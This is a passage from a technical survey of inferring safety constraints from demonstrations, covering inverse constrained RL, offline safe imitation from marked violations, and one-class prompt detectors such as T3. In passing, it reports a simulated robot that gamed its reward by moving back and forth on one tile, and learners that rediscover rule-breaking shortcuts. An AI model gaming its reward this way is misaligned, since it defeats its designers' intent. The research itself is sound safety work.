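This works only if every demonstration obeys the constraint. If one driver in a hundred cuts through the pedestrian aisle, a ban on the aisle gives that trip a probability of zero, so the algorithm can't select the ban. Scobee and Sastry mention this as a drawback, particularly for data that nobody has labeled as successes and failures.

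### Letting the learner make the mistakes

Checking candidates one by one is practical in a small grid, but a walking robot has infinitely many possible states. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a neural network to score each state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Their example has two bridges. The lower one is the shorter way to the goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The expert knows this and takes the upper bridge. The learner practices in a simulator that doesn't include the lion.

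Training alternates between two steps:

- The learner trains a policy that earns as much reward as it can while avoiding whatever the network currently scores as forbidden.
- The network compares the learner's trajectories with the expert's. Training raises its scores on the expert's trajectories and lowers them on the learner's.

At first the network forbids almost nothing, so the learner takes the lower bridge. The expert never goes there, so the lower bridge's score falls. In the next round the learner must find another route, and if that also differs from the expert's, its score falls too. Once the learner behaves like the expert, the two adjustments cancel out and the network stops changing. An extra loss term keeps scores close to 1 unless there is evidence against them, which favors constraints that forbid little.

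The dataset contains only examples of compliance, so training uses the learner's own attempts as negative examples. Nobody labels these attempts, and many of their steps are legal, such as the walk up to the bridge. They are useful because the learner is trying to earn reward, so it keeps finding the violations that would earn the most.

Anwar and colleagues first tested this on a robot that was supposed to circle a track and collect rewards from marked tiles. Without a constraint, it moved back and forth on one tile and earned more than the expert. With the learned constraint, it drove around the track. They then forbade two simulated walking robots from going behind a line, although walking backward was easier for them than walking forward. Both learned to perform as well as the expert.

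Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the constraint inferred from a four-legged "ant" still worked for a simple point-shaped robot and for an ant with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level performance. Two alternative methods produced constraints that the new robots never violated, but these forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than they would have by ignoring the constraint. One of those methods had done just as well as Anwar and colleagues' method on the original ant. A constraint can therefore fit one robot's behavior very well and still be far too strict, which only shows when someone uses it for something else.

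A robot's performance can also be a misleading measure of a learned constraint. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, reran one of the walking experiments in which Anwar and colleagues' method had clearly beaten a plain classifier. They found that the two methods had about the same *overlap* between the learned and true forbidden regions, which is the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one. The classifier gave a score of 0.5 to states that both the expert and the learner visited, and policy training treated this as a small violation that it could never eliminate. When Peng and Billard changed the cutoff to 0.2, the classifier's reward caught up with that of Anwar and colleagues' method.

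### Positive-unlabeled learning

The classifier has trouble with shared states because it wrongly treats all of the learner's states as forbidden. Those states are actually unlabeled, and only the demonstrated states have a reliable label, "permitted". *Positive-unlabeled learning* is the branch of statistics that deals with data like this, where some items are known positives and the rest may be positive or negative.

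Peng and Billard applied it to constraints. They trained a classifier to distinguish demonstrated states from the learner's states, then corrected for the fact that many permitted states don't appear in demonstrations. The correction assumes that every permitted state has the same chance f of carrying a label, whatever the state is. This is called the *selected completely at random* assumption, and it implies

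P(labeled | state) = f × P(permitted | state).

If f is 0.4, a state that is certainly permitted should score 0.4, and one that is certainly forbidden should score 0. A cutoff of 0.5 would reject both. The right cutoff is half of f, which is 0.2 here. Peng and Billard treated f as a setting to tune and used cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.3 in their experiments.

The assumption fails when experts have habits. Suppose the forklift driver has two permitted 12-minute routes and always takes the one past the canteen. The states on the other route have no chance of being labeled, so their scores fall toward zero and any sensible cutoff classifies them as forbidden. Peng and Billard's method partly avoids this because it discards any trial that doesn't earn more reward than the demonstration, including trials that follow the other 12-minute route. But a trial that follows part of that route and then cuts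 through the pedestrian aisle does earn more, so all of its states go into the unlabeled set, including the permitted ones.

They also noticed that the network could forget. Once the network learns that an area is forbidden, the learner stops going there, so the area disappears from the new training data and its score can drift back up. To counter this, they stored the most suspicious states from each round and kept training on them.

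*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) drops the random-labeling assumption. Its method again keeps only the trials that earn more reward than the demonstration. Within those trials, it marks a state as forbidden if it is farther than a set distance from the nearest demonstrated states, then trains an ordinary classifier to separate demonstrated states from marked ones. The path leading to the lion's bridge is close to where the expert walked, so it stays permitted, while the middle of the bridge is far away and gets marked.

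Peng and Billard tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to stay below speed limits its users never stated. The constraint their method learned from 30 demonstrations had an overlap of 0.87 with the true one, compared with 0.77 for Anwar and colleagues' method. The resulting policy was too fast in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and colleagues' policy.

The distance is a guess about how large the forbidden region is. At zero, almost everything the expert didn't visit is treated as forbidden. Peng and Billard admit it is tricky to choose, and for one walking robot they set it by assuming that about 80% of the states in an unconstrained robot's trials were forbidden. In another of their tasks, where an arm had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders, a cautious setting produced a constraint that covered 94% of the truly forbidden space. The arm broke the true rule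 in fewer than 1% of steps, but more than half of the space marked as forbidden was actually permitted.

### Counterfactual KKT

Letting the learner make mistakes is harmless in a good simulator. Without one, somebody has to collect the mistakes in the real world. *ICSDICE*, a method from 2024, avoids new trials by learning from a fixed dataset, but it needs recordings of other policies that may have broken the rule, in addition to expert demonstrations.

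*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents *Counterfactual KKT*, a method that learns the constraint from compliant demonstrations alone. The method first uses the demonstrations to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then gets evidence from the demonstrations and from imagined alternatives to them.

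The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard result in optimization theory, make it possible to infer constraints from the demonstrations. Roughly, if a small change to the best permitted path would increase the reward, some constraint must be blocking that change. For example, if a robot walks in a straight line half a meter from a shelf when a closer path would be quicker, it is probably at the edge of a forbidden zone. If no such change would help, the path gives no evidence of a constraint there.

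Zhang and colleagues turned these conditions into a loss for a neural network that represents the constraint. The loss penalizes the network for classifying any expert step as forbidden, or if the learned constraint doesn't account for the expert passing up more reward. It also discourages solutions that place every expert step far from any boundary. The KKT conditions link all the steps of a trajectory, but training on the full version was numerically unstable, so they apply the conditions to one step at a time, which only approximates the theory.

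The imagined alternatives rest on a lemma that makes the forklift argument exact. The lemma assumes that the expert's trajectory earns the most reward that any permitted trajectory can. An agent could instead start from some state on that trajectory, take H different actions, and then continue in the best permitted way. If the agent earns more than the expert does from the same state, at least one of the H steps was forbidden.

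For the proof, suppose that none of the H steps was forbidden. The rest of the trajectory is permitted by definition, so the whole alternative is permitted. It therefore can't earn more than the expert's trajectory, which is the best permitted one. If there is no permitted way to continue after the H steps, the lemma sets the alternative's value to minus infinity, so it can't earn more than the expert's in that case either.

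Counting the reward after the H steps is important because a forklift that turns the wrong way down a fast corridor may be ahead for a minute and then reach a dead end. Its short-term gain doesn't show whether the corridor is forbidden.

In practice, the method works like this:

1. Take a stretch of consecutive expert steps, by default 24.
2. Make 64 altered versions by adding random noise to the expert's actions.
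3. Use the learned dynamics to predict where each version would lead, and do the same for the expert's original actions.
4. Add up the reward for each version, plus an estimate of what the agent could still earn from the final state.
5. Keep the versions that beat the expert's original actions, and train the network to treat them as violations.

These versions are synthetic violation examples, which a model derives from compliance examples and no robot carries out. They may not all be violations, because the lemma assumes exact dynamics, exact future values and a perfect expert, and the method has none of these. They also differ considerably from what the expert did. In the robot experiments, the noise was so large that most altered actions ended up at the limit of what the robot's motors allow. The expert therefore has to be better than some very different behavior, not just slight variations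 on its own.

Zhang and colleagues used the true constraints to check how often the selected alternatives broke the rule. On five simulated robots, between 92% and 100% of the alternatives did so at least once. We can't tell from the lemma which step was the violation, so the method trains on the average over all 24 steps. Between 75% and 100% of the individual states were forbidden, so on the worst robot a quarter of the states treated as violations were permitted. On a robot that wasn't allowed behind a certain line, none of the selected alternatives broke the rule in the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last, because the robot needs time to cross the line. A method that looked only one step ahead would have missed these violations.

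### What Counterfactual KKT achieved

The first set of neural-network tests used four two-dimensional mazes with hidden obstacles. The forbidden regions inferred by Counterfactual KKT had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true ones, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also received 7,000 steps of data that might include violations. The largest gap was on a disk-shaped obstacle (0.815 against 0.428).

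The methods' scores have different scales, so Zhang and colleagues drew each method's map by marking the 15% of the maze with the highest scores as forbidden. This is a fair way to compare which places each method ranks as most suspicious. But it doesn't test whether a method can estimate how much of the maze is forbidden, which is the part that is hard to infer from compliance examples. The 15% cutoff also limits the possible scores. If a tenth of a maze were truly forbidden, even a perfect ranking would get an overlap of only 0.67.

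They then used the maps to plan routes. The share of steps inside a forbidden region was lower than with ICSDICE in all four mazes, falling from 17.4% to 4.2% in one and from 14.0% to 8.0% in another. Errors in the map don't explain all the remaining violations, because a planner with the true map still clipped corners in up to 6% of steps.

The second set used five simulated robots. Counterfactual KKT learned each constraint from about 50,000 expert steps, and ICSDICE received the same steps plus 200,000 from other policies. Between 23% and 74% of those extra steps broke the constraint, depending on the robot. The table shows the average violations per 1,000-step episode.

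| Robot and what was forbidden | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Ant, turning its joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper, bending its foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Half-cheetah, going behind a line | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker, moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

A method that does better after losing four-fifths of the data, including all the real violations, is impressive. Real violations may still be useful, since nobody had labeled these and ICSDICE had to work out which ones they were. The half-cheetah result is also uncertain, because the number of violations varied more between training runs than between methods. The robots' final policies still trained on the extra data, after the learned constraint had filtered out the steps that looked forbidden. Zhang and colleagues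 did this to make the comparison with ICSDICE fair, but only the constraint came from purely compliant data.

The most informative experiment removed each source of evidence in turn. With only the imagined violations, the network ranked states fairly well (average AUROC 0.778) but classified every step in the test data as forbidden. Two of the robots trained on this constraint had no violations, because they hardly moved. With only the KKT conditions on expert steps, the average AUROC was 0.564, little better than guessing, and the network classified too many steps as permitted on four of the five robots. With both, the AUROC was 0.749, and the share of steps classified as permitted was much closer to the true share.

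We would expect this from the theory, but it is a little surprising to see it so clearly in a neural network, and with violations that a model generated. Even the combined result had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on two of the robots, so the learned constraint was a poor guide to states that the expert hadn't visited.

Prior knowledge can make the problem much easier. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the learner the type of constraint, such as "stay in front of some line", and left only one number unknown. A different algorithm, also based on the KKT conditions, needed only one demonstration. It placed the half-cheetah's line at −2.98, when the true position was −3, and got the size of an obstacle for a simulated quadcopter exactly right. For the ant robot, it estimated −2.05 instead of −3, which would ban the robot from a strip of permitted ground.

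### If the reward or the expert is wrong

All of these methods require knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. If the forklift driver avoids the quicker route because it is bumpy and hurts her back, the true reward of that route might be −14. An observer who counts only minutes would wrongly infer that the route is forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Violations rose on all five robots, from 54.3 to 133.5 per episode on the half-cheetah and from 15.3 to 89.4 on the ant with the joint limit. They rose because the KKT conditions depend on which small changes would increase the reward, and a network can get these wrong even when it predicts the amount of reward well. When they also trained the network to match the slope of the true reward, the half-cheetah's violations fell back to 51.1,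 but the ant's fell only to 67.0. This remedy requires the true reward, so it can't be used when the reward is unknown.

Robot tasks often have a simple reward, such as distance or time. The reward a person maximizes when writing a good answer is much less clear, so these methods would be hard to apply directly to a chatbot's training data.

The other assumption is that the expert is good at the task. In a version of Scobee and Sastry's formula with a parameter β, P(route) is proportional to exp(βR). A high β describes an expert who almost always finds the best route, and a β of zero describes one who picks at random. The forklift calculation used β = 1. If the driver is less concerned about time and β is 0.1, forbidding the −9 route makes her choice only 1.8 times more probable, instead of 20 times. If she doesn't know about the quicker route, her behavior is no evidence of whether it is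 forbidden, and an observer who thinks she is an expert will be wrongly confident that it is.

Peng and Billard use a margin to allow for imperfect experts. A trial counts as suspicious only if it beats the demonstration by more than the user thinks a permitted trial could. A larger margin prevents some false bans, but it also makes the method miss any real prohibition that reduced the expert's performance by less than the margin.

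Recent work has mostly kept these assumptions and changed how the learner uses the evidence. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on the same exponential formula. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticize Anwar and colleagues' method for scoring a trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps. A hundred steps that each score 0.99 give a product of only 0.37, so a long and almost certainly safe trajectory can look forbidden. The learner may also take a few doubtful steps if the reward is high enough. Papadopoulos and Vouros estimate the value of each action separately instead of trying to recover the constraint, and train the learner to value actions in unfamiliar states no more highly than actions in the closest demonstrated ones.

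### What behavior can't reveal

Even with a perfect expert and unlimited demonstrations, the constraint may not be *identifiable*, meaning that several constraints would produce exactly the same behavior. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming the reward is known and looking for the smallest constraint that explains the data.

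If the reward isn't known, it can be impossible to tell whether a demonstrator avoids something because it is forbidden or because they strongly dislike it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one whose reward includes a suitable penalty. They also show that a reward learned this way may not carry over to new dynamics or new constraints.

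In the forklift example, an observer could forbid the 9-minute route or add a penalty of 10 to it, which gives it a reward of −19. Either way, the driver takes the 12-minute route about 95% of the time. Suppose building work then slows the other two routes to 25 and 28 minutes. A robot with the penalty will switch to the 9-minute route, because −19 is better than −25, while a robot with the ban will stay out of the pedestrian aisle and arrive late. The demonstrations looked the same under both hypotheses because the difference appears only when obeying the rule takes much longer than breaking it.

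Looking for the smallest constraint stops the learner from forbidding everything, but it does so by treating anything the expert had no reason to do as permitted. That is reasonable if the robot will do the same job in the same place, but riskier if a developer wants to use the constraint for other jobs, which is one of the main reasons to learn a constraint rather than copy the expert.

The 15-minute route might go past a store of gas cylinders where forklifts are forbidden. The driver never took it because it was slow, and an observer would learn little more than that from any number of ordinary deliveries. If a robot with the learned constraint is later sent to the other end of the building, the shortest route may be the one past the cylinders. The constraint doesn't rule out that route, but it could have if the data had included one labeled record of a forklift breaking the rule there.

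## Adding recorded violations to demonstrations

Suppose a developer wants to train a robot forklift driver from a warehouse's recordings of thousands of past trips, without letting the robot practice in the building. Safety staff have marked a few dozen trips as unsafe, perhaps after a complaint or a near miss. Nobody has checked the rest, so they are unlabeled, and some probably break the rules too.

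Researchers call this *offline safe imitation learning*, where "offline" means that the learner gets only stored episodes. Counterfactual KKT required a known reward and demonstrations that all obeyed the rule. Here the learner has neither, but it does have some labeled violations.

Plain imitation, or *behavior cloning*, makes the recorded actions more probable. If 30% of the recorded trips cut through the pedestrian aisle, the robot will do so about 30% of the time. Removing the marked trips helps only a little, because most of the violations are among the trips nobody checked. Keeping only the fastest trips would increase the violations, because cutting through the aisle makes a trip faster.

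### Learning a cost from marked episodes

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, first train a network that gives every combination of state and action a predicted cost between 0 and 1. They have no labels for individual steps, so they compare short pieces of episodes, five steps long. Each comparison uses one piece from a marked episode and one from an unlabeled episode. If C_m and C_u are the total predicted costs of the two pieces, then

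P(the marked piece is worse) = exp(C_m) / (exp(C_m) + exp(C_u)),

and the loss is −log P. If the network gives the marked piece a cost of 3 and the unlabeled piece a cost of 1, P is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it gives them the opposite costs, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the cost of steps that are more common in marked episodes. Some comparisons are misleading, because an unlabeled piece can be just as unsafe as a marked one, but on average the marked pieces are worse. A second loss term encourages the network to represent steps from the same piece similarly.

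The next stage trains the policy to imitate the unlabeled episodes while keeping its predicted long-run cost under a limit. Burnwal and colleagues implement the limit as a penalty, adding to the ordinary imitation loss a weight times the policy's expected cost from the start of an episode onward. The weight rises when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones and falls when they have a lower one.

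The method never sees a reward, so it relies on the recorded drivers being good at their job. A theorem in the paper says that the policy's expected reward is at least

the recorded drivers' reward − (2ε / (1 − γ)) × √D.

D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, ε is the most that a single action can change the expected reward, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. The theorem implies that a policy that stays close to high-reward behavior can't lose too much reward, which explains the design. But the bound is too loose to guarantee much. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the factor in front of √D is 200ε, so even a D of 0.01 allows a loss of 20ε.

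### Tempting violations

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks. In three of them, a walker, a swimmer and an ant had to move as fast as possible under a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot had to circle near a boundary, reach a series of goals or press a series of buttons while avoiding hazards. The unlabeled episodes all earned fairly high rewards but varied in how unsafe they were. The 50 marked episodes came from the most unsafe 30%.

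The marked episodes earned between 9% and 43% more reward than the average unlabeled episode, depending on the task. They show violations that increase reward, such as driving through the pedestrian aisle to finish early. These violate a binding prohibition, and they are the violations a reward-seeking agent is most likely to copy or rediscover.

In two of the tasks, Burnwal and colleagues also tried marking unsafe episodes that earned little reward. None of the methods they tested learned a safe policy from these. They point out that a robot can earn little reward in many ways, such as standing still or going back and forth, and a few dozen episodes can't cover them all. This explanation is plausible, since a robot would learn little about the pedestrian aisle from recordings of clumsy driving. But the researchers also added low-reward episodes to the unlabeled set, so the experiment doesn't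 isolate the effect of the marked ones.

With tempting violations, OSIL was about as safe as a reference policy trained on the same episodes with the true rewards and costs. Plain imitation earned high rewards but was much less safe. Averaged over the tasks, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best alternative. Burnwal and colleagues also replaced OSIL's learned costs with the true ones. This made almost no difference in the three speed tasks and improved the results in the circle task. In the goal and button tasks it increased the reward, which suggests that the learned costs had made the robot too cautious.

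Cutting the number of marked episodes in the circle task from 50 to 20, 10 and 5 gradually reduced safety, though OSIL stayed ahead of the alternatives. Shrinking the unlabeled set from 673 episodes to 100 also made results worse. OSIL tolerated some labeling mistakes, and it still beat the alternatives when a fifth of the "marked" episodes were really random draws from the unlabeled set.

### Subtracting bad behavior or moving away from it

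An earlier method, SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023, treats the unlabeled data as a mixture. If a share s of it resembles the marked episodes and the rest is good, then

good behavior = (unlabeled behavior − s × marked behavior) / (1 − s).

Suppose s is 40%, and forklifts are in the pedestrian aisle 4% of the time in the unlabeled trips and 10% of the time in the marked ones. The formula gives (4 − 0.4 × 10) / 0.6 = 0, so good drivers never go there. If forklifts are at the loading dock 10% of the time in both sets, it gives (10 − 4) / 0.6 = 10%, so the dock is fine. SafeDICE then imitates this estimated good behavior.

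Real trips don't divide so neatly, because some drivers cut a corner of the aisle and others drive its full length. Burnwal and colleagues give this as the reason SafeDICE performed similarly to plain imitation on most tasks in their tests.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) raise a different objection in *UNIQ*, that what remains after the subtraction is only as good as the unlabeled data. If the other drivers were slow and clumsy, SafeDICE will copy them. Their method instead looks for a policy as different as possible from the marked behavior. It jointly learns a reward that is low on the marked episodes and a policy that maximizes that reward.

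Like pushing a language model away from bad answers, pushing a policy away from recorded violations doesn't specify what it should do instead. A forklift that drives in circles in the storage hall is very different from one that cuts through the aisle, but it does no useful work. UNIQ reduces this problem by producing the final policy through weighted imitation, which favors some of the stored actions over others.

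### Good and bad demonstrations together

A developer can also supply a few episodes that are known to be good. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, present a method called ContraDICE that uses good, bad and unlabeled episodes. Let d be how often the policy takes each action in each state, and let d_G and d_B be the same for the good and bad episodes. ContraDICE minimizes

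KL(d ‖ d_G) − α × KL(d ‖ d_B).

The first term pulls the policy toward good behavior and the second pushes it away from bad behavior. The number α determines how strong the push is. Writing out the divergences gives

(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d log d_G + α Σ d log d_B.

The last two sums are linear in d. The first sum is *convex*, meaning bowl-shaped, so the whole expression is convex as long as 1 − α isn't negative. In a convex problem, any policy that small changes can't improve is the best overall. If α is above 1, the bowl turns upside down and training can get stuck at a bad extreme.

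At a hypothetical junction, good drivers turn left half the time and bad drivers turn left 80% of the time. With α = 0, the best policy copies the good drivers and turns left 50% of the time. With α = 0.5, it turns left 20% of the time, and as α approaches 1 it almost never does. With α = 2, the best policy is still never to turn left. But if training starts with a policy that turns left more than about 94% of the time, each small improvement makes it turn left more often, until it always turns left, the choice bad drivers prefer.

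Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets from nine simulated tasks, including walking and moving objects with a robot hand. Each dataset had one good episode, either 10 or 25 bad ones, and a large unlabeled set. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 roughly to an expert. Adding the bad episodes raised the average score from 78.8 to 94.1, with gains on all 18 datasets of between 0.3 and 57.6 points. The researchers set α separately for each dataset, which gave the full method some extra flexibility.

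A simple adaptation of an older method, trained on the same three kinds of data, averaged 9.2, well below the 26.4 from plain imitation of the unlabeled set. So bad demonstrations can make results worse if the algorithm uses them poorly.

Hoang and colleagues then varied the number of bad episodes on the walking and hand tasks. ContraDICE did well with a single bad episode, and ten were enough to reach its best performance on every task. A modified version that allows α to be 1 or more generally performed poorly.

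However, the "bad" episodes in these experiments didn't break any rule. They came from random actions, half-trained robots and imperfect copies of human demonstrations. A robot that learns to avoid them is mostly learning to be competent, and a very competent driver may still cut through the pedestrian aisle.

### Finding the violating step

A forklift trip marked as a violation might last nine minutes and include only 20 seconds in the pedestrian aisle. Because the label covers the whole trip, a robot that treated every step as forbidden would also avoid the permitted driving and never leave the storage hall.

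The learner can infer which steps in a marked trip are allowed because those steps are also common in unmarked trips. It therefore needs some compliant behavior to interpret a violation label, even if nobody has labeled that behavior as compliant.

The comparison is uninformative if the unlabeled episode is itself a violation. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, the predecessor of OSIL, address this by comparing groups of episodes, which they call *bags*. They train a cost network to give a bag of K marked episodes a higher average cost than a bag of K unlabeled ones. If a share q of the unlabeled episodes is compliant, the chance that an unlabeled bag contains at least one of them is

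1 − (1 − q)^K.

If only 10% of episodes are compliant, the chance of including at least one is 10% for a single episode, 57% for a bag of eight and 99.9% for a bag of 64. But one compliant episode barely lowers the average cost of a large bag, so the theory also assumes that all violations have similar costs.

In the experiments, each bag held 128 pieces of episodes, each five or ten steps long. Some pieces of marked episodes are harmless, but averaging over many pieces reduces the effect of these wrong labels. The policy then imitates the unlabeled episodes, giving far more weight to those with a low predicted cost. An episode with a predicted cost of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with a cost of 3.

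The table shows how much less safe each policy was than a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so a negative number means the policy was safer than the reference. T-REX-WBC learns from pairs of single pieces instead of bags.

| Task | Plain imitation | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
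| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling near a boundary | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest in the speed tasks, and in every task it earned at least 85% of the reward that plain imitation did. But single pairs worked much better in the circle task, so bags aren't always an advantage. Larger bags were clearly safer for the swimmer, but bag size made very little difference in the goal task.

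SafeDICE did worse than plain imitation on the swimmer, which is surprising because the unlabeled set contained only very safe and very unsafe episodes, as SafeDICE assumes. Intermediate episodes therefore can't be the whole reason for its poor performance.

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, use more informative labels. Their robot learns by acting, and a labeler accepts or rejects what it has done so far. They assume that nothing can undo a violation, so the chance that an episode is still acceptable can only fall over time. Their network writes this chance as a product with one factor between 0 and 1 for each step:

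P(no violation up to step t) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t.

If the first four factors are 1, 0.99, 0.3 and 1, the chance is about 0.3, almost entirely because of the third step. Each step gets a cost of −log p, where p is its factor, which is 1.2 for the third step and almost zero for the others. To require that about 90% of episodes be acceptable, Low and colleagues limit the average total cost to −log 0.9, or about 0.105. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so a policy that meets this limit has an average predicted chance of at least 90%.

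Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks in which an episode was acceptable if it had no more than 25 unsafe steps. The network received neither this limit nor a definition of an unsafe step. With 1,000 labeled episodes, the trained robots averaged fewer than 25 unsafe steps in all 12 tasks. Robots trained with a simpler network, which estimated a cost for each step and a separate limit, did so in only two. The researchers also checked the predicted costs directly and found that, on several robots, they peaked close to the step at which the true count of unsafe steps passed 25.

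The labels gave the network quite a lot of information about when violations occurred. In the walking tasks, each 1,000-step episode had a label every 20 steps, so 1,000 episodes could supply 50,000 labels. If an episode is acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the violation must have occurred between them. When Low and colleagues reduced the labels to one every 100 steps, the ant did no worse, but the walker's average rose from 22.6 unsafe steps to 28.0 and its reward fell by 17%. With a single label at the end of each episode, only two of four robots stayed within the limit, even with 5,000 labeled episodes. The half-cheetah averaged 50.8 unsafe steps.

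TraCeS also did best in a small test with a human labeler. After training on 100 labeled episodes per run, the half-cheetah stayed upright in 20 of 30 test episodes (67%), compared with 15 (50%) and 10 (33%) for two other methods. These results are encouraging, but 30 test episodes per method is a small sample.

### What a recorded violation is worth

Hoang and colleagues found that ContraDICE reached its best performance with either one good episode and ten bad ones, or three to five good episodes and no bad ones. They conclude that two to five bad episodes are about as useful as one good episode. But the first option already includes a good episode, so the ten bad ones replaced two to four good ones, which is 2.5 to 5 bad episodes for each good one.

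This rate probably doesn't apply to prohibitions. The bad episodes showed a lack of skill, and they came from the same source as most of the unlabeled data. Nearly everything else in the unlabeled set was expert behavior, so a network that could recognize the bad episodes could find the expert ones by elimination. Few real collections have this makeup. Hoang and colleagues also always kept at least one good episode, so their results don't show whether bad episodes could replace good ones entirely.

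There may be no single rate for prohibitions, because an observer can infer a ban on the quick route from ordinary deliveries far more easily than a ban on the slow route past the gas cylinders. With marked violations, the observer can learn either ban without knowing what the drivers want, which is why OSIL and SafeMIL can work without a reward.

In these simulated tasks, a few dozen marked violations can make an imitator much safer when its other data contains violations too. The experiments with OSIL and SafeMIL don't show whether marking violations is the best use of a labeler's time, because they always use the 50 labels to mark violations and never to confirm that 50 other episodes are compliant. A simulator that records the true costs would make this comparison easy.

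The robots also faced the same task in testing as in the marked episodes. Burnwal and colleagues warn that an agent may not learn to avoid kinds of bad behavior missing from the marked set. Outside a simulator, OSIL and SafeMIL could at least use near misses a warehouse has already recorded, whereas a robot trained with TraCeS commits new violations while it learns.

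## Detectors trained only on acceptable text

A company that runs a chatbot may not want to collect violations, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks and any collection of known attacks is somewhat out of date. The company already has plenty of ordinary requests, and it could use these to train a *one-class detector*, which learns what acceptable text looks like and flags whatever differs from it.

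### Measuring how unusual something is

Statisticians and engineers developed one-class methods long before chatbots, for jobs such as spotting faults in machines. Each method represents items as lists of numbers, treats each list as a point in space, and draws a boundary around the acceptable points.

One way is to fit a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the acceptable points and measure how far a new point x is from its center. The *Mahalanobis distance*, which P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, is

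√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of the acceptable points and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.

Suppose a company's acceptable messages average 40 words and 4 sentences, with standard deviations of 10 words and 1 sentence. Longer messages usually have more sentences, with a correlation of 0.8. Two new messages each have 60 words, but one has 6 sentences and the other has 2. Both messages are two standard deviations from the average on each count, so their ordinary distance from the center is 2.8 standard deviations. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because only the second message breaks the usual pattern. A limit of 3 on Mahalanobis distance would flag only the second message.

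David Tax and Robert Duin proposed enclosing the acceptable points in the smallest possible sphere, while allowing for some outliers. A plain sphere centered on the average couldn't separate the two messages, since both are 2.8 from the center. The *one-class support vector machine* (SVM), which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues published in 1999, can draw a more flexible boundary. It uses a similarity function, called a kernel, to map the points into another space, then finds the flat surface that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. In the original space, that surface can be a curved outline that follows the data. A setting called ν caps the share of training examples outside the boundary, at 5% when ν = 0.05. With the most common kernel, the sphere method gives the same boundary.

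All of these methods assume that forbidden text is unusual and permitted text isn't. A 40-word message in 4 sentences has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even if it asks how to poison a neighbor, while a harmless 60-word message written as one sentence has a distance of 7.9. Using more informative features than word and sentence counts helps a great deal, but the detector still needs the assumption, because examples of compliance alone are consistent with a rule that forbids nothing.

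### Trust The Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue that developers should model safe use instead of listing harms. Their detector, T3, begins with three *text encoders*, networks that turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. For each encoder, T3 compares a new prompt with a reference set of safe prompts. It draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbor in the reference set. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbor among the other prompts being tested. This gives four features:

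- *precision* is 1 if the new prompt is inside at least one reference ball, and otherwise 0;
- *density* measures how many reference balls contain the new prompt;
- *recall*, which here has nothing to do with the share of violations caught, is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball;
- *coverage* is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference prompt, and otherwise 0.

With three encoders, each prompt gets 12 numbers. T3 fits a density model, either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class SVM, to the numbers for safe prompts. It gives a high anomaly score to any prompt whose numbers would be rare among safe ones.

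T3 is trained on about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions to assistants, such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. It needs far fewer, since its AUROC was already about 0.90 with 1,000. When T3 checked a small language model's output every 20 tokens (word pieces), generation took only 1.5% to 6% longer.

The one-class SVM version of T3 had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on six collections of toxic and hateful text, compared with 0.79 to 0.89 for the guard model DuoGuard. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, reached 0.92 to 0.98 and narrowly beat T3 on one of the six.

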